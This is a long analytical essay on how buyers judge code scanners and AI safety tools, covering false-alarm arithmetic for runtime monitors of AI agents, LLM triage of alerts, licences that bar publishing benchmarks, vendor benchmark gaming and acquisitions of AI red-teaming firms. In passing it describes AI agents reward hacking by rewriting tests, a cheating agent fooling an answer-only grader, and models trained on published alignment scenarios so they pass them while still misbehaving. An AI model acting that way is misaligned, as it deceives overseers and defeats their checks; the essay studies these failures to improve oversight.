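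Facebook at first ran its analyser, Infer, overnight on its whole Android codebase, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the reports to suitable programmers. Almost none of the programmers acted on them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. The team then ran Infer on each change as it came up for code review, and programmers fixed more than 70% of what it reported, even though the analysis and its false-alarm rate had not changed.

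Facebook's programmers explained that during code review they were already thinking about the code a warning referred to. To deal with a report from the overnight list, they had to switch from one problem to another, often in code somebody else wrote.

I would not put the whole jump down to timing, though.

The overnight reports covered old code, where the most harmful flaws had probably already been found. In a Google survey, programmers judged 74% of the problems flagged while building a program to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the shared repository. Facebook's programmers may therefore have fixed more of the problems in the newer reports partly because those problems mattered more. Either way, the overnight version of Infer achieved almost nothing despite meeting Coverity's target for false alarms.

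Monitors such as Apollo Research's Watcher have the advantage of timing because they step in while an AI agent is working. But when they block an action, they resemble checks that stop a build, and Google required those checks to produce no false alarms.

### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Customers of a runtime monitor may end up in much the same position as a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms.

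The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and it mostly refers to what another analyst called "benign triggers", where the tool detects what it should but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analyst thought the rule was poor but felt unable to switch it off.

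Alignment diagnostics will probably flag a lot of harmless behavior. An agent that rewrites a test may be reward hacking, or the user may have asked for a new test. A monitor with access to the edit but not the request can't distinguish the two cases, however well it detects edits.

It's harder to say how much damage alert fatigue does. In 2013, attackers stole card data from customers of Target, the US retailer. Target's new $1.6 million detection tool had raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the alarm, but they don't establish this. They also cite an earlier study in which security staff did not see false alarms as a major problem. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues,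 points out that there has been little quantitative work.

### The arithmetic of rare misbehaviour

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and the agent hacks its task in 1% of them. The company buys a monitor that catches 90% of hacks and flags 5% of clean sessions.

- 100 sessions contain a hack, and the monitor flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 sessions are clean, and the monitor flags 495 of them.
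- Precision is 90 / (90 + 495), or 15%.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, she works for 65 minutes per hack found.

This monitor flags 5% of clean sessions, and 85% of its alarms are false, so the vendor could truthfully give either number as its false-alarm rate. People use the term "false-positive rate" for both. Coverity's 20% target is a share of alarms, whereas Apollo Research's figure of less than 1% for Watcher Lite is a share of harmless actions, so the two can't be compared directly. Converting one kind of rate to the other depends on how often the agent misbehaves, which may be what the buyer is using the monitor to learn.

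To meet Coverity's target here, the 90 real alarms must make up 80% of the total, so the monitor can raise at most 90 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 22.5 false ones. That is about 0.23% of the 9,900 clean sessions, which is 22 times lower than 5%.

In general, if a share *b* of sessions contain a hack, the monitor catches a share *r* of them, and the buyer accepts that a share *s* of alarms are false, the monitor may flag at most this share of clean sessions:

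f = b × r / (1 − b) × s / (1 − s).

With *r* at 90% and *s* at 20%, this gives:

| Sessions with a hack | Precision if the monitor flags 5% of clean sessions | Highest flag rate on clean sessions that meets the 20% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.23% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.023% |

If the AI developer makes hacks ten times rarer, the precision of the same monitor drops from 15% to below 2%. The developer has improved the model, but the people reading the alarms will find the monitor much worse.

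Programmers who see many false warnings may also get worse at telling which ones are real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, in which people practised on alarms and then judged a new set in which 32% were real threats. Those who had practised on sets with 12% real threats caught fewer threats and raised more false alarms than those who had practised on sets with 52%.

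### Can language models read the alarms instead?

A language model can check scanner warnings cheaply and without the boredom a person would feel. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) ran Semgrep on 2,740 small Java test programs, about half of them flawed, and passed its reports to a language model that read the code and judged whether each report was right. The model cut the false alarms from 560 to 64 and kept 1,233 of the 1,273 real flaws Semgrep had found. The run took 45 minutes and about 122 calls to the model. A person spending five minutes on each of the roughly 1,800 reports would need about 150 hours.

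After this triage, precision was 95%, and the system flagged 4.8% of the safe programs. The 95% depends on a test set in which half the programs are flawed. If only 1% were flawed and the system's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 15%, the same as the monitor's above.

Judging by the recall figures for each category, 33 of the 40 real flaws the model threw out were trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. The model removed all 26 false alarms in that category, but also about half of the real flaws. Ameen and colleagues suggest that such flaws can depend on an application's design and security policy, which are harder to see in the code. That is a bad sign for alignment diagnostics, because whether an agent's shortcut counts as a hack often depends on what the user wanted.

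Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, report that their filter, which learns from past false alarms, scored 98.8% at identifying false alarms. The test set contained only six real flaws, and the filter discarded three of them. A filter that discarded every report would have scored 97.7%.

They also tried the filter on software at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where it cut one scanner's false alarms from 30 to 6 and another's from 149 to 8. They caution that this doesn't show whether the filter kept the reports of real flaws, but their figures for precision, the share of reports that are correct, allow an estimate. A scanner with *F* false alarms and precision *P* makes F × P / (1 − P) correct reports. The first scanner's precision rose from 42% to 68%, so its correct reports fell from about 22 to 13. The second's rose from 65% to 85%, so its correct reports fell from about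 277 to 45. If the published figures are right, the filter discarded more than four-fifths of the real flaws that the second scanner had found.

Guan and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. A current model would probably do better, but triage has two limits that a stronger model doesn't remove.

Triage can't recover a flaw that the detector missed, because the triage model receives only what the detector flagged. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats a related criticism of machine-learning filters in security centres, that they are "end of pipe" solutions, which clean up the alarms without fixing the noisy detector.

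The other is that the triage model may make the same mistakes as the detector, especially if both are language models reading the same transcript. Centific's cheating agent fooled a grader that read only its final answer. If a detector flagged that session, a triage model reading the same answer might well be fooled too and dismiss the alarm. A triage model that checks the state of the software would be much harder to fool.

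Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre, who made the right decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. A filter that learns from such decisions will learn the wrong ones too. Guan and colleagues describe a version of their filter that learned from unchecked feedback and ended up discarding every real flaw, but they call part of this comparison an "illustrative scenario", so they may not have measured it.

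Suppose the company with 10,000 sessions adds a triage model that performs as well as the one in QASecClaw. Its 585 alarms shrink to about 144, of which 87 are real hacks. Precision rises from 15% to 61%, a big improvement but still short of Coverity's target. The triage model also dismisses three real hacks. This hardly matters if the errors are random, but it is serious if those three are the only examples of one kind of hack, because the model will probably keep dismissing that kind. The company could recheck a random sample of the 441 dismissed alarms, but a sample of 50 would miss all three hacks about 70% of the time.

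## Why could buyers not tell a good scanner from a poor one?

A company could usually try a scanner on its own code before buying it. The trial revealed false alarms within hours but showed almost nothing about missed flaws. Customers who later learned what a scanner had missed often couldn't tell other buyers, because the vendor's licence forbade it.

### What a sales trial shows

Bessey and colleagues describe Coverity's trials. A salesperson and an engineer visited the customer, and the engineer ran the tool on code he had never seen, often millions of lines. At first he ran it in the morning and presented the results that afternoon, which left no time to pick out the best reports. He also had to explain on the spot any report that anyone asked about.

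Suppose a customer's code contains 500 flaws, and two vendors each run a trial on it:

| | Cautious tool | Thorough tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 250 |
| Correct reports | 54 | 175 |
| Precision | 90% | 70% |
| Recall | 11% | 35% |
| Chance that at least one of the first three reports is false | 27% | 66% |

The thorough tool finds more than three times as many flaws, but its engineer is much more likely to have to defend a false alarm in the first few minutes. A customer who checked all 310 reports would notice that the thorough tool found more, but one who only sat through the two meetings might well prefer the cautious tool. Neither customer could calculate recall, because nobody knows that there are 500 flaws. Vendors therefore win more sales by improving precision than by improving recall.

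Bessey and colleagues write that missed errors usually don't matter because "they are invisible," but they describe some exceptions. Some customers planted bugs in their code and asked why the tool hadn't found them. Many checked whether it found important past bugs. The easiest sale was to a team that had been badly hurt by a bug the week before, if the tool found that bug. If it didn't, the hundreds of other bugs it found made no difference.

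One bug is a very small sample, though. Suppose a good tool finds half of all bugs, a poor one finds a fifth, and the buyer thinks the tool is equally likely to be either. If it finds last week's bug, the chance that it is the good one rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%. A list of 20 past bugs would be far more informative, since the good tool would find about ten of them and the poor one about four. A large company could compile such a list from its own records, but a small one might not have 20 serious bugs.

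### The economics of hidden quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, but the argument also applies to scanners. Suppose half the scanners are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 70 to supply, and the other half are worth 20 and cost 10.

1. A buyer who can't tell them apart expects a value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, so she pays at most 60.
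2. The good suppliers need at least 70, so they leave.
3. Buyers realise that only poor tools remain, and the price falls to 20.

The poor suppliers still make a profit of 10 per sale. But the market loses the gain of 30 that each good tool would have created, even though buyers would have paid 70 or more for a tool they knew was good.

The result depends on the share of tools that are good. If that share is *q*, the buyer pays up to 20 + 80*q*, and the good suppliers stay as long as this is at least 70, which requires *q* to be at least 62.5%. With 70% good tools the price is 76 and everyone stays, but with 60% the price is 68 and the good suppliers leave.

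In the model, suppliers know how good their tools are, buyers know the average quality, and a good supplier can't prove that its tool is good. Scanners fit these assumptions only roughly. Vendors often don't know their own scanners' recall, and buyers who overestimate the average tool will pay too much. Most of the cost of software also comes before the first sale, so a vendor that has already built a good scanner would rather sell it for 60 than not at all. A low price does harm later, when the vendor decides whether to pay for a better version.

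Since trials reveal precision, the model mainly predicts that scanner vendors will invest too little in recall. Coverity preferred fewer false alarms to more bugs found, which fits this prediction but doesn't prove it, because programmers' impatience with false alarms would have led the company to the same choice.

Besides trials, there are three common remedies: warranties, reputation and independent tests.

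A warranty can help buyers tell good tools from poor ones if it costs a poor supplier more than a good one. Suppose a supplier promises to pay 120 if its tool misses a serious flaw, which happens to 10% of customers with a good tool and 90% with a poor one. The promise costs the good supplier an average of 12 per sale and the poor supplier 108. If the tool sells for 100 and other costs are 70 for the good supplier and 10 for the poor one, the good supplier makes 18 per sale and the poor one loses 18. Buyers can therefore trust any supplier that makes the promise, because a poor supplier would lose money by making it.

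Some AI testing companies promise much less than this. HiddenLayer's *Master Services Agreement* warrants competent, professional service and caps the company's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months. Patronus AI's *Terms of Use* (2023), which cover a platform for evaluating language models, state that its reports "are not a guarantee" of a model's performance. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) offer its AI services "as is". Such terms are normal for software, and a supplier can hardly insure every use of its tool. But a poor supplier can offer the same terms as a good one, so they don't help buyers choose.

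A scanner's reputation is slow to help buyers, because a flaw it misses may cause no trouble for years, and whoever is then harmed may prefer not to publicise it. An independent test could tell every buyer at once how well the scanner works, if the tester were allowed to publish the results.

### Licences that forbid comparisons

A DeWitt clause is a licence term that forbids customers from publishing test results or comparisons of a product. It is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher. Miller and Heymann, in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, trace it to 1983, when Oracle changed its licence in response to a conference paper that compared seven database systems, including Oracle's.

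They wrote in 2021, just after the White House had specified the use of code-scanning tools in an executive order. Their statement quotes the licences of three commercial static analysers without naming the vendors:

- The first tells customers not to "perform, publish, or release to any third parties any benchmarks or other comparisons". Read literally, it may forbid even a private comparison.
- The second forbids customers to "disclose Software output" to anyone outside without written approval.
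- The third forbids disclosing "any comparison of the results" with those of other products.

Miller had a personal interest in the matter. He and Kupsch were able to publish their 2009 test of Coverity and Fortify, which missed most of the serious flaws, because the licences then allowed it. Both products' licences now prohibit publishing such results. Years after the paper came out, lawyers for one of the two companies demanded that the University of Wisconsin withdraw it. The university's lawyers fought the demand and won.

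The later licences affected what the same group could publish. *Bad and good news about using software assurance tools* (Kupsch, Heymann and colleagues, 2016) describes the group's experience with six scanners. It names the three free ones but calls the commercial ones "Comm-Java-Tool-1", "Comm-C-Tool-1" and "Comm-C-Tool-2", so readers cannot tell which commercial product had which problem.

DeWitt clauses also restricted the US government. The Department of Homeland Security funded the Software Assurance Marketplace, or SWAMP, where programmers could upload their software, run several scanners on it and get one merged report. Different scanners find different flaws, so the department wanted to tell users what each one covered to help them choose a good combination. The clauses prevented this, according to *Vendor Truth Serum*, by Klass, a law professor, and Burger, a computer scientist.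 They looked for a legal way for public and private bodies to share such results, but concluded that even a bad contract is binding.

The law has helped a little. In *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, a state court ruled in 2003 against the maker of McAfee antivirus software, which had put a notice on its disks and download page banning customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The company had quoted the ban to an online magazine after an unfavourable review of its firewall. The court prohibited the notice, mainly because it called the ban one of the "rules and regulations" of installing the software, which could mislead customers into thinking that the ban came from the law. The ruling therefore didn't outlaw DeWitt clauses in general. The company had defended them as accepted industry practice and submitted other companies'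 licences as evidence.

In 2016 Congress passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. Klass and Burger treat the Act as a solution for consumers only. They propose a similar law for companies and public bodies, along with a ban on DeWitt clauses in federal purchasing.

Vendors do have good reason to worry about outside tests, because many of them are bad. Kästner (2018), in *A small taste of what we're up against*, complained about a public benchmark that contained real defects its makers hadn't noticed. When a tool reported one of these, the testers counted it as a false alarm, so a good tool got a bad score. Kästner works for a toolmaker, AbsInt, but the problem he describes is real. Testers can also set a tool up badly. Kupsch and colleagues found that with almost any scanner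 it was easy to choose options that produced about as many warnings as the program had lines.

But a vendor can guard against bad tests without banning all of them. Klass and Burger praise a Microsoft licence that lets customers publish benchmark results under conditions a careful tester would mostly meet anyway: they must disclose everything needed to repeat the test, give the dates and version numbers, and follow Microsoft's guidance on performance.

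### Government tests that named no winner

NIST was able to test named tools by getting their makers to take part. *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008* (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009) describes the first round. NIST chose six open-source programs, three in C and three in Java, each with between 23,000 and 132,000 lines. Nine tools and services took part, including Fortify, Veracode and FindBugs but not Coverity. Most of the makers ran their own tools, and had two weeks to return the results. NIST accepted only versions built before the makers had received the programs, so that nobody could tune a tool to those programs.

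Researchers from NIST and the non-profit MITRE then checked some of the warnings. The makers could dispute the findings, and one, GrammaTech, got several changed. NIST published each tool's reports under the tool's real name in 2009.

A buyer still couldn't use SATE to choose a scanner, and NIST warned against trying. The researchers had checked only a small, non-random selection of warnings and changed their criteria partway through. They also had no list of the flaws in the six programs, so they couldn't measure recall. One "tool" was a team of human reviewers, and Veracode had people remove some of the obvious false alarms from its results before submitting them.

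The National Security Agency measured scanners' recall on artificial test cases but withheld the names of the tools. Jesse, who wrote up a 2011 talk about the study on Mozilla's wiki, called the anonymity "lame" and noted that the average tool attempted only 8 of the 13 classes of weakness. Most flaws were found by one tool or none. This was useful evidence about scanners in general and a good argument for buying more than one, but a buyer couldn't tell which tools to combine.

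The NSA released its test cases, so anyone with the tools could repeat the study, but a customer whose licence contained a DeWitt clause would have had to keep the results private.

### Benchmarks that vendors win

Vendors could publish results for their own products. In August 2015 the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, released a free benchmark with over 20,000 small test cases, some with real flaws and some that looked dangerous but were safe. A tool's score was the percentage of flaws it caught minus the percentage of safe cases it flagged, so a tool that flagged everything scored zero.

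A month later, Contrast Security's press release *US Department of Homeland Security-funded project documents weak performance of application security* (2015) gave the company's own product a score of 92% on the benchmark. The best commercial static analyser got 33%, and the best commercial scanner that attacks a running website from outside got 17%. The department had funded the benchmark, but Contrast was using the results to sell its own product.

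Contrast's product watches a program from the inside while it runs, so it can only find flaws in code that runs during testing. Veracode (2015) objected, among other things, that the benchmark came with a script that exercised every input form, which a real customer would rarely have. Veracode suggested multiplying the score by the share of code that testing would realistically run, such as 65%, which would cut Contrast's 92% to about 60%. That is still far above 33%, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

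Veracode also objected to the scoring formula. A tool that catches 65% of flaws and flags 35% of safe cases scores 30, and so does a tool that catches 30% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. Buyers with enough staff to check the warnings might much prefer the first. Veracode had mixed interests, since it sold the kinds of scanner that had done badly and also resold Contrast's product.

OWASP (2016) concluded that the benchmark was worth developing but moved it back to "incubator" status until it had several supporters and was independent of vendors. The board was "not comfortable" with how a technically limited, early-stage project had served to promote one vendor's tool.

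Even an independent benchmark loses value once its answers are public. A vendor can adjust its scanner to recognise patterns in the test cases, which raises its score even if the scanner gets no better at finding flaws in other software.

Vendors still publish their own benchmarks. Sarah Johnson (2026), in *Everyone Wins Their Own Benchmark*, writes that almost every time, "the vendor who publishes the benchmark wins the benchmark". She includes her employer, Endor Labs, which sells security tools and had won its own benchmark a few weeks earlier.

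Vendors can get this result without lying. Suppose ten equally good tools take a test with five separate measures, and luck alone decides which one comes first on each. A given tool has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of winning at least one. If every vendor publishes only the measures on which it won, buyers will see several tools in first place and none ranked lower. The choice of measure can matter a lot. Kolega.Dev, whose staff published both results, ranked first on one F score and sixth on another, as described earlier.

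The list of known flaws matters just as much. Endor's researchers pooled everything the tools had found and then searched the code by hand for more. Only the manual search found 43% of the flaws on the final list. Without it, the list would have shrunk from 100 flaws to 57, so a tool that found 40 of them would have scored 70% instead of 40%. As Johnson points out, a flaw that both the tools and the researchers missed still doesn't lower any tool's score.

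She argues that a vendor's benchmark is still worth reading because buyers can learn from it what the company is trying to improve. She trusts benchmarks more when vendors disclose their methods, show the range of results and admit where the product did badly. By her own account, Endor published precision and recall, including for categories where two general AI models beat it, but not how much its results varied between runs.

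### Antivirus laboratories did better

Independent laboratories have regularly tested antivirus programs, which look for malicious software, and published the results by product name. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, published scores for the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 every two months in 2013 and 2014. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, gave buyers a very clear comparison of false alarms in its *False Alarm Test March 2014* (2014): ESET and Panda had one each, Avast had 95, and Baidu had 111, which the laboratory labelled "crazy many".

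These laboratories had an easier job than anyone testing scanners. New malicious programs appear constantly, so a laboratory can collect them, confirm that they are harmful and count how many each product misses. The products were also easy to get, because vendors sold them to the public or gave them away.

Some vendors tried to cheat on tests. In 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly accused Qihoo 360 of submitting products that behaved very differently from the ones its customers used. The test versions had the engine of a rival, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off, while ordinary users got the opposite by default. According to The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015), the laboratories said this gave users considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. They withdrew the certifications they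 had given Qihoo that year. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that Qihoo denied supplying a different version and pulled out of their tests.

Within a week, the laboratories accused Tencent as well. *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015) reproduces their statement. Tencent had tuned its public product, rather than a special version, to do well in AV-TEST's speed test. This brought ordinary users little benefit and could even have weakened their protection. AV-TEST had earlier described a product that skipped files with certain names, so a virus could avoid being scanned by using one of those names.

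A reader who had worked on antivirus software blamed the tests. He argued in the comments that laboratories should get products the way customers do and give the test files random names. Those precautions are sensible, though they would not stop every kind of tuning. The vendors' efforts to cheat suggest that the scores influenced sales.

Independent testing was harder for security products sold to companies. NSS Labs, a testing firm, published poor results for CrowdStrike in 2017 and later sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), alleging a boycott and licences that stopped it from buying products to test. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that NSS Labs admitted its CrowdStrike test was incomplete, retracted the results and apologised. A judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly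 because NSS Labs hadn't shown harm to the market, and the firm dropped the case rather than amend it.

Meanwhile, NSS Labs had started removing the names of low-scoring vendors from its reports, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Buyers could then no longer tell a product that had failed from one that NSS Labs hadn't tested.

The lawsuit also drew attention to who writes the rules for tests. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice pointed out that AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department took no position on whether there had been a conspiracy, but urged the court not to assume that AMTSO deserved the legal protection available to balanced standards bodies.

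### What AI companies' terms allow

Some AI companies use DeWitt clauses too, but not all do. Gray Swan's 2024 terms don't list publishing test results among the forbidden uses. Patronus AI's 2023 terms don't either, but they limit customers to internal use and forbid republishing material from its platform. A cautious lawyer might well read that as covering the reports.

An undated licence from Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor, forbids customers from publishing "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests". The company also advertises Prisma AIRS, a product for securing AI systems. If the same clause covers Prisma AIRS, its buyers face the same obstacle as buyers of code scanners.

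The terms of the AI system under test can also restrict what customers publish. Cognition sells AI coding agents, and its *Master Services Agreement* forbids customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". A customer who published a diagnostic's count of how often the agent hacked its tasks would probably break that term.

None of the nine restrictions listed in OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to publish test results, but one forbids them to bypass OpenAI's "protective measures or safety mitigations", which testers sometimes need to do. MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes an approach closer to Microsoft's. It lets companies publicise their results on its AI safety benchmark, AILuminate, but requires their statements to be "clear and correct".

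These are only a few agreements, so they don't show how common such terms are. AI evaluators also face an obstacle that scanner testers didn't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that AI developers' usage policies generally prohibit prompts that draw out a range of undesirable outputs, and that breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. A tester may have to provoke a model's misbehaviour to check whether a diagnostic catches it, and could lose access to the model for doing so.

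## What happened when free scanners had to earn money?

Open-source scanners avoid the problem of DeWitt clauses because their licences let anyone run, read, change and share the code, so users can publish comparisons. That is why Kupsch and colleagues could name the three free scanners they tested. But somebody has to pay the programmers, and two widely used free scanners, Nessus and Semgrep, became less free once companies depended on them for income.

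### What open core sells

An open-core company gives away a basic edition under an open-source licence and sells further features or content. With a scanner, the free part is usually the engine that does the searching. Customers pay for deeper analysis, support, dashboards that track flaws across many projects, or extra rules that define what the engine looks for.

Sacra, which analyses private companies, describes the free edition of the AI testing kit Promptfoo as largely a way to find customers. In July 2025, Promptfoo had more than 125,000 programmers using its free software and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies running its enterprise platform, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

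Suppose such a company has 100,000 users, and 1% of them pay $1,000 a year, for revenue of $1 million. To double its revenue, the company can attract another 100,000 users, or it can move a popular feature into the paid edition and persuade another 1% of its existing users to pay. The second is much quicker, which is tempting if investors expect fast growth. The company also has a reason to restrict rivals, who can build products on the free engine and take some of its paying customers.

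### Nessus and OpenVAS

In 1998 Renaud Deraison started Nessus, a program that searches a network for machines with known weaknesses. He released it under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell a program as long as they pass on the source code under the same terms. In 2002 he co-founded the company Tenable to develop it, and by 2005 he estimated that 75,000 organisations used it.

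In *Nessus closes source*, Fyodor (2005) told users of his own free network scanner, Nmap, how Tenable had closed Nessus in two steps. In February 2005, Tenable restricted the plug-ins, the small scripts that each test for a particular weakness. Consultants now had to fax Tenable for permission before using Nessus for a client. In October, Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but no longer open source. The new version was on average twice as fast as Nessus 2, which would stay under the GPL and get bug fixes.

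*Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) reported Deraison's two reasons for closing the source. Rivals were selling or renting out machines with Nessus on them, so Tenable was paying to improve its competitors' products. He also complained that outsiders hadn't helped: "Virtually nobody has ever contributed anything to improve the scanning engine". Fyodor took no position on the decision, but he thought the second complaint was the most useful lesson and urged his readers to contribute more to free software.

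The GPL allowed anyone to fork Nessus 2 (copy the code and develop it separately), but Deraison thought this unlikely. He told InternetNews, in *Is Open Source Nessus Closing Its Source?*, that the engine was under the GPL but most of the plug-ins were not, so a fork's developers would have to write most of its security checks from scratch.

He was wrong about the fork, because within a month Barabas (2005) was telling a security mailing list about one, Tim Brown's OpenVAS. But he was right about the work involved. Edge (2009) reported in *OpenVAS replacing Nessus in Debian* that the maintainer of Nessus in Debian, a major version of Linux, did not ask for OpenVAS to replace it until August 2009. Brown said that OpenVAS then had almost everything in the old open set of plug-ins and a good deal more, but his team was still replacing the ones that Tenable claimed as its own. By then the fork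 was also earning money from tests, through a company called Greenbone that sold a professional feed of them but gave its work back as free software.

### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep is one of the rule-based scanners from the RealVuln test. On 13 December 2024 its maker, Semgrep (2024), announced several changes in *Important updates to Semgrep OSS*. The engine stayed open source, but:

- Other vendors could no longer use the company's rules in competing products or in services sold over the internet. This included rules that outsiders had contributed.
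- Some information in the scanner's output moved to the commercial engine, and so did the remaining experimental features.

Semgrep wanted to keep its rules out of competing services and to distinguish its free edition from its paid one. It expected most users not to notice, and said the missing output was internal data it had never promised to keep stable.

Delbare, who runs the competitor Aikido, disagreed in *Launching Opengrep*. The missing data included "fingerprints", which help a team recognise the same warning from one scan to the next, and the record of warnings that users had chosen to ignore. Without this data, a team may have to dismiss the same false alarms again. Delbare also objected to restricting access to rules that volunteers had written, and guessed, without offering evidence, that investors might be behind it. As a rival, he isn't the best source on that.

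In January 2025, Aikido launched a fork called Opengrep. Delbare writes that ten direct competitors joined it, and he names executives from eight, including Endor Labs. According to SecurityWeek, Endor Labs promised that rules would not be locked to one vendor. Delbare also stated openly that the sponsors wanted to "commoditize" static analysis, making it cheap and interchangeable, so that they could compete on fixing flaws instead of finding them.

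The rules hadn't been fully open before the change. According to Semgrep, the old licence already included the Commons Clause, which restricts selling, so the company was tightening an existing restriction. The competitors were probably protecting their own supply of a useful component as well as defending a principle.

Semgrep's paid edition can also do taint analysis across files, which the free edition can't. If one file reads a visitor's input and another puts it into a database command, the free edition can miss the connection. Opengrep promised to add this analysis, along with Windows support. Semgrep's free edition now runs on Windows too, perhaps partly because of the competition.

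In a student project, Galiev, Zavadskii and colleagues ran both scanners on the C# version of the Juliet test suite. Each caught 671 of 56,391 flawed points, or 1.2%, and raised 4,673 false alarms. The lenient scoring credited any warning within five lines of the flaw. The two scanners share an engine and probably used much the same rules, so the identical results aren't surprising. The fork had kept the scanner available to competitors, but on this test it found no more flaws than the original.

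### OpenAI and Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. Promptfoo attacks a customer's AI application to find its weaknesses, and also compares different companies' models. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. The price is undisclosed, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reported that Promptfoo had been valued at $86 million in July 2025.

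Promptfoo said it had 350,000 users, 130,000 of them active each month. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that Promptfoo would remain open source and keep supporting a range of providers and models. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source version, which The Next Web reported would stay under its existing licence.

Promptfoo has so far remained open source. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found it still under the permissive MIT licence on 9 November, with a release two weeks earlier and a code change that day. The free edition allows up to 10,000 probes, or test attacks, a month. Sacra's August list of supported providers includes OpenAI's rivals Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

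It is harder to tell how many contributors now work outside OpenAI. The project had over 248 contributors at the time of the deal and has stayed active since, but OpenAI's own staff could account for much of that activity. If they now write nearly all the code, few outsiders will know it well enough to maintain a fork. Eight months is also a short time to judge whether the promise will hold. Tenable kept the Nessus engine open for about three years after the company was founded.

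Meanwhile, OpenAI retired its hosted testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) gives the shutdown date as 30 November. Customers could recreate their tests by hand, but OpenAI (2026) warned in its migration guide that some scores might differ and that graders based on language models needed checking again. A company that saw its AI agent's score fall after the move couldn't immediately tell whether the agent or the grader had changed. Worse, Gonzales notes, the old test could silently stop running and the release could go ahead as if it had passed. Promptfoo's users are better protected against such a shutdown because they can keep a working copy on their own machines.

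### Who is buying the testing firms?

Promptfoo was one of several AI testing firms to find a larger owner:

- Zscaler, a security company, announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025.
- Anaconda, which supplies software for data scientists, announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026.
- CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy both Fiddler AI and Dreadnode in November 2026, as reported by Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, gives the combined price in her title.

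Agent Security Index compares six commercial platforms, three of which are on this list. It also ranks ten open-source tools by popularity on GitHub, and the top three belong to OpenAI, NVIDIA and Tencent.

These owners have different conflicts of interest. CrowdStrike and Zscaler sell protection, so alarming test results can help them sell more. OpenAI sells the models and agents, so it gains when they look safe and when rivals' models look worse. It could favour its own models without changing Promptfoo's licence, for example by writing more attacks that work on other companies' models. There is no sign it has done so.

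### What an open licence protects

If OpenAI did bias the tests, outsiders would have a decent chance of noticing. They could compare the new code with the old, rerun both versions on the same models and publish the difference. They could also keep using the old version or start a fork. With a closed tool, customers would see only that the scores had changed.

The threat of a fork puts some pressure on a scanner's owner, but only if somebody can afford to make one. Semgrep's competitors organised Opengrep in about a month because they had money and a shared interest, while OpenVAS needed years to rebuild its tests. An open engine is of limited use to a buyer if the tests that make it valuable are closed.

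Publishing alignment tests can also make them less reliable. A programmer who changes her code until a published rule no longer flags it has usually removed the flaw, but an AI developer who trains a model on published test scenarios may only teach it to behave well in those scenarios. This can happen by accident, because text on the public web often ends up in training data.

Anthropic published 70 scenarios with Petri 2.0. A developer could train a model that misbehaves in 20% of such situations until it passes all 70. If the training fixed nothing else, the model would still fail about 14 of 70 new, unpublished scenarios. A supplier therefore has a legitimate reason to keep its best tests secret, but customers then can't check whether those tests are any good.

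### Free tools that everyone depends on

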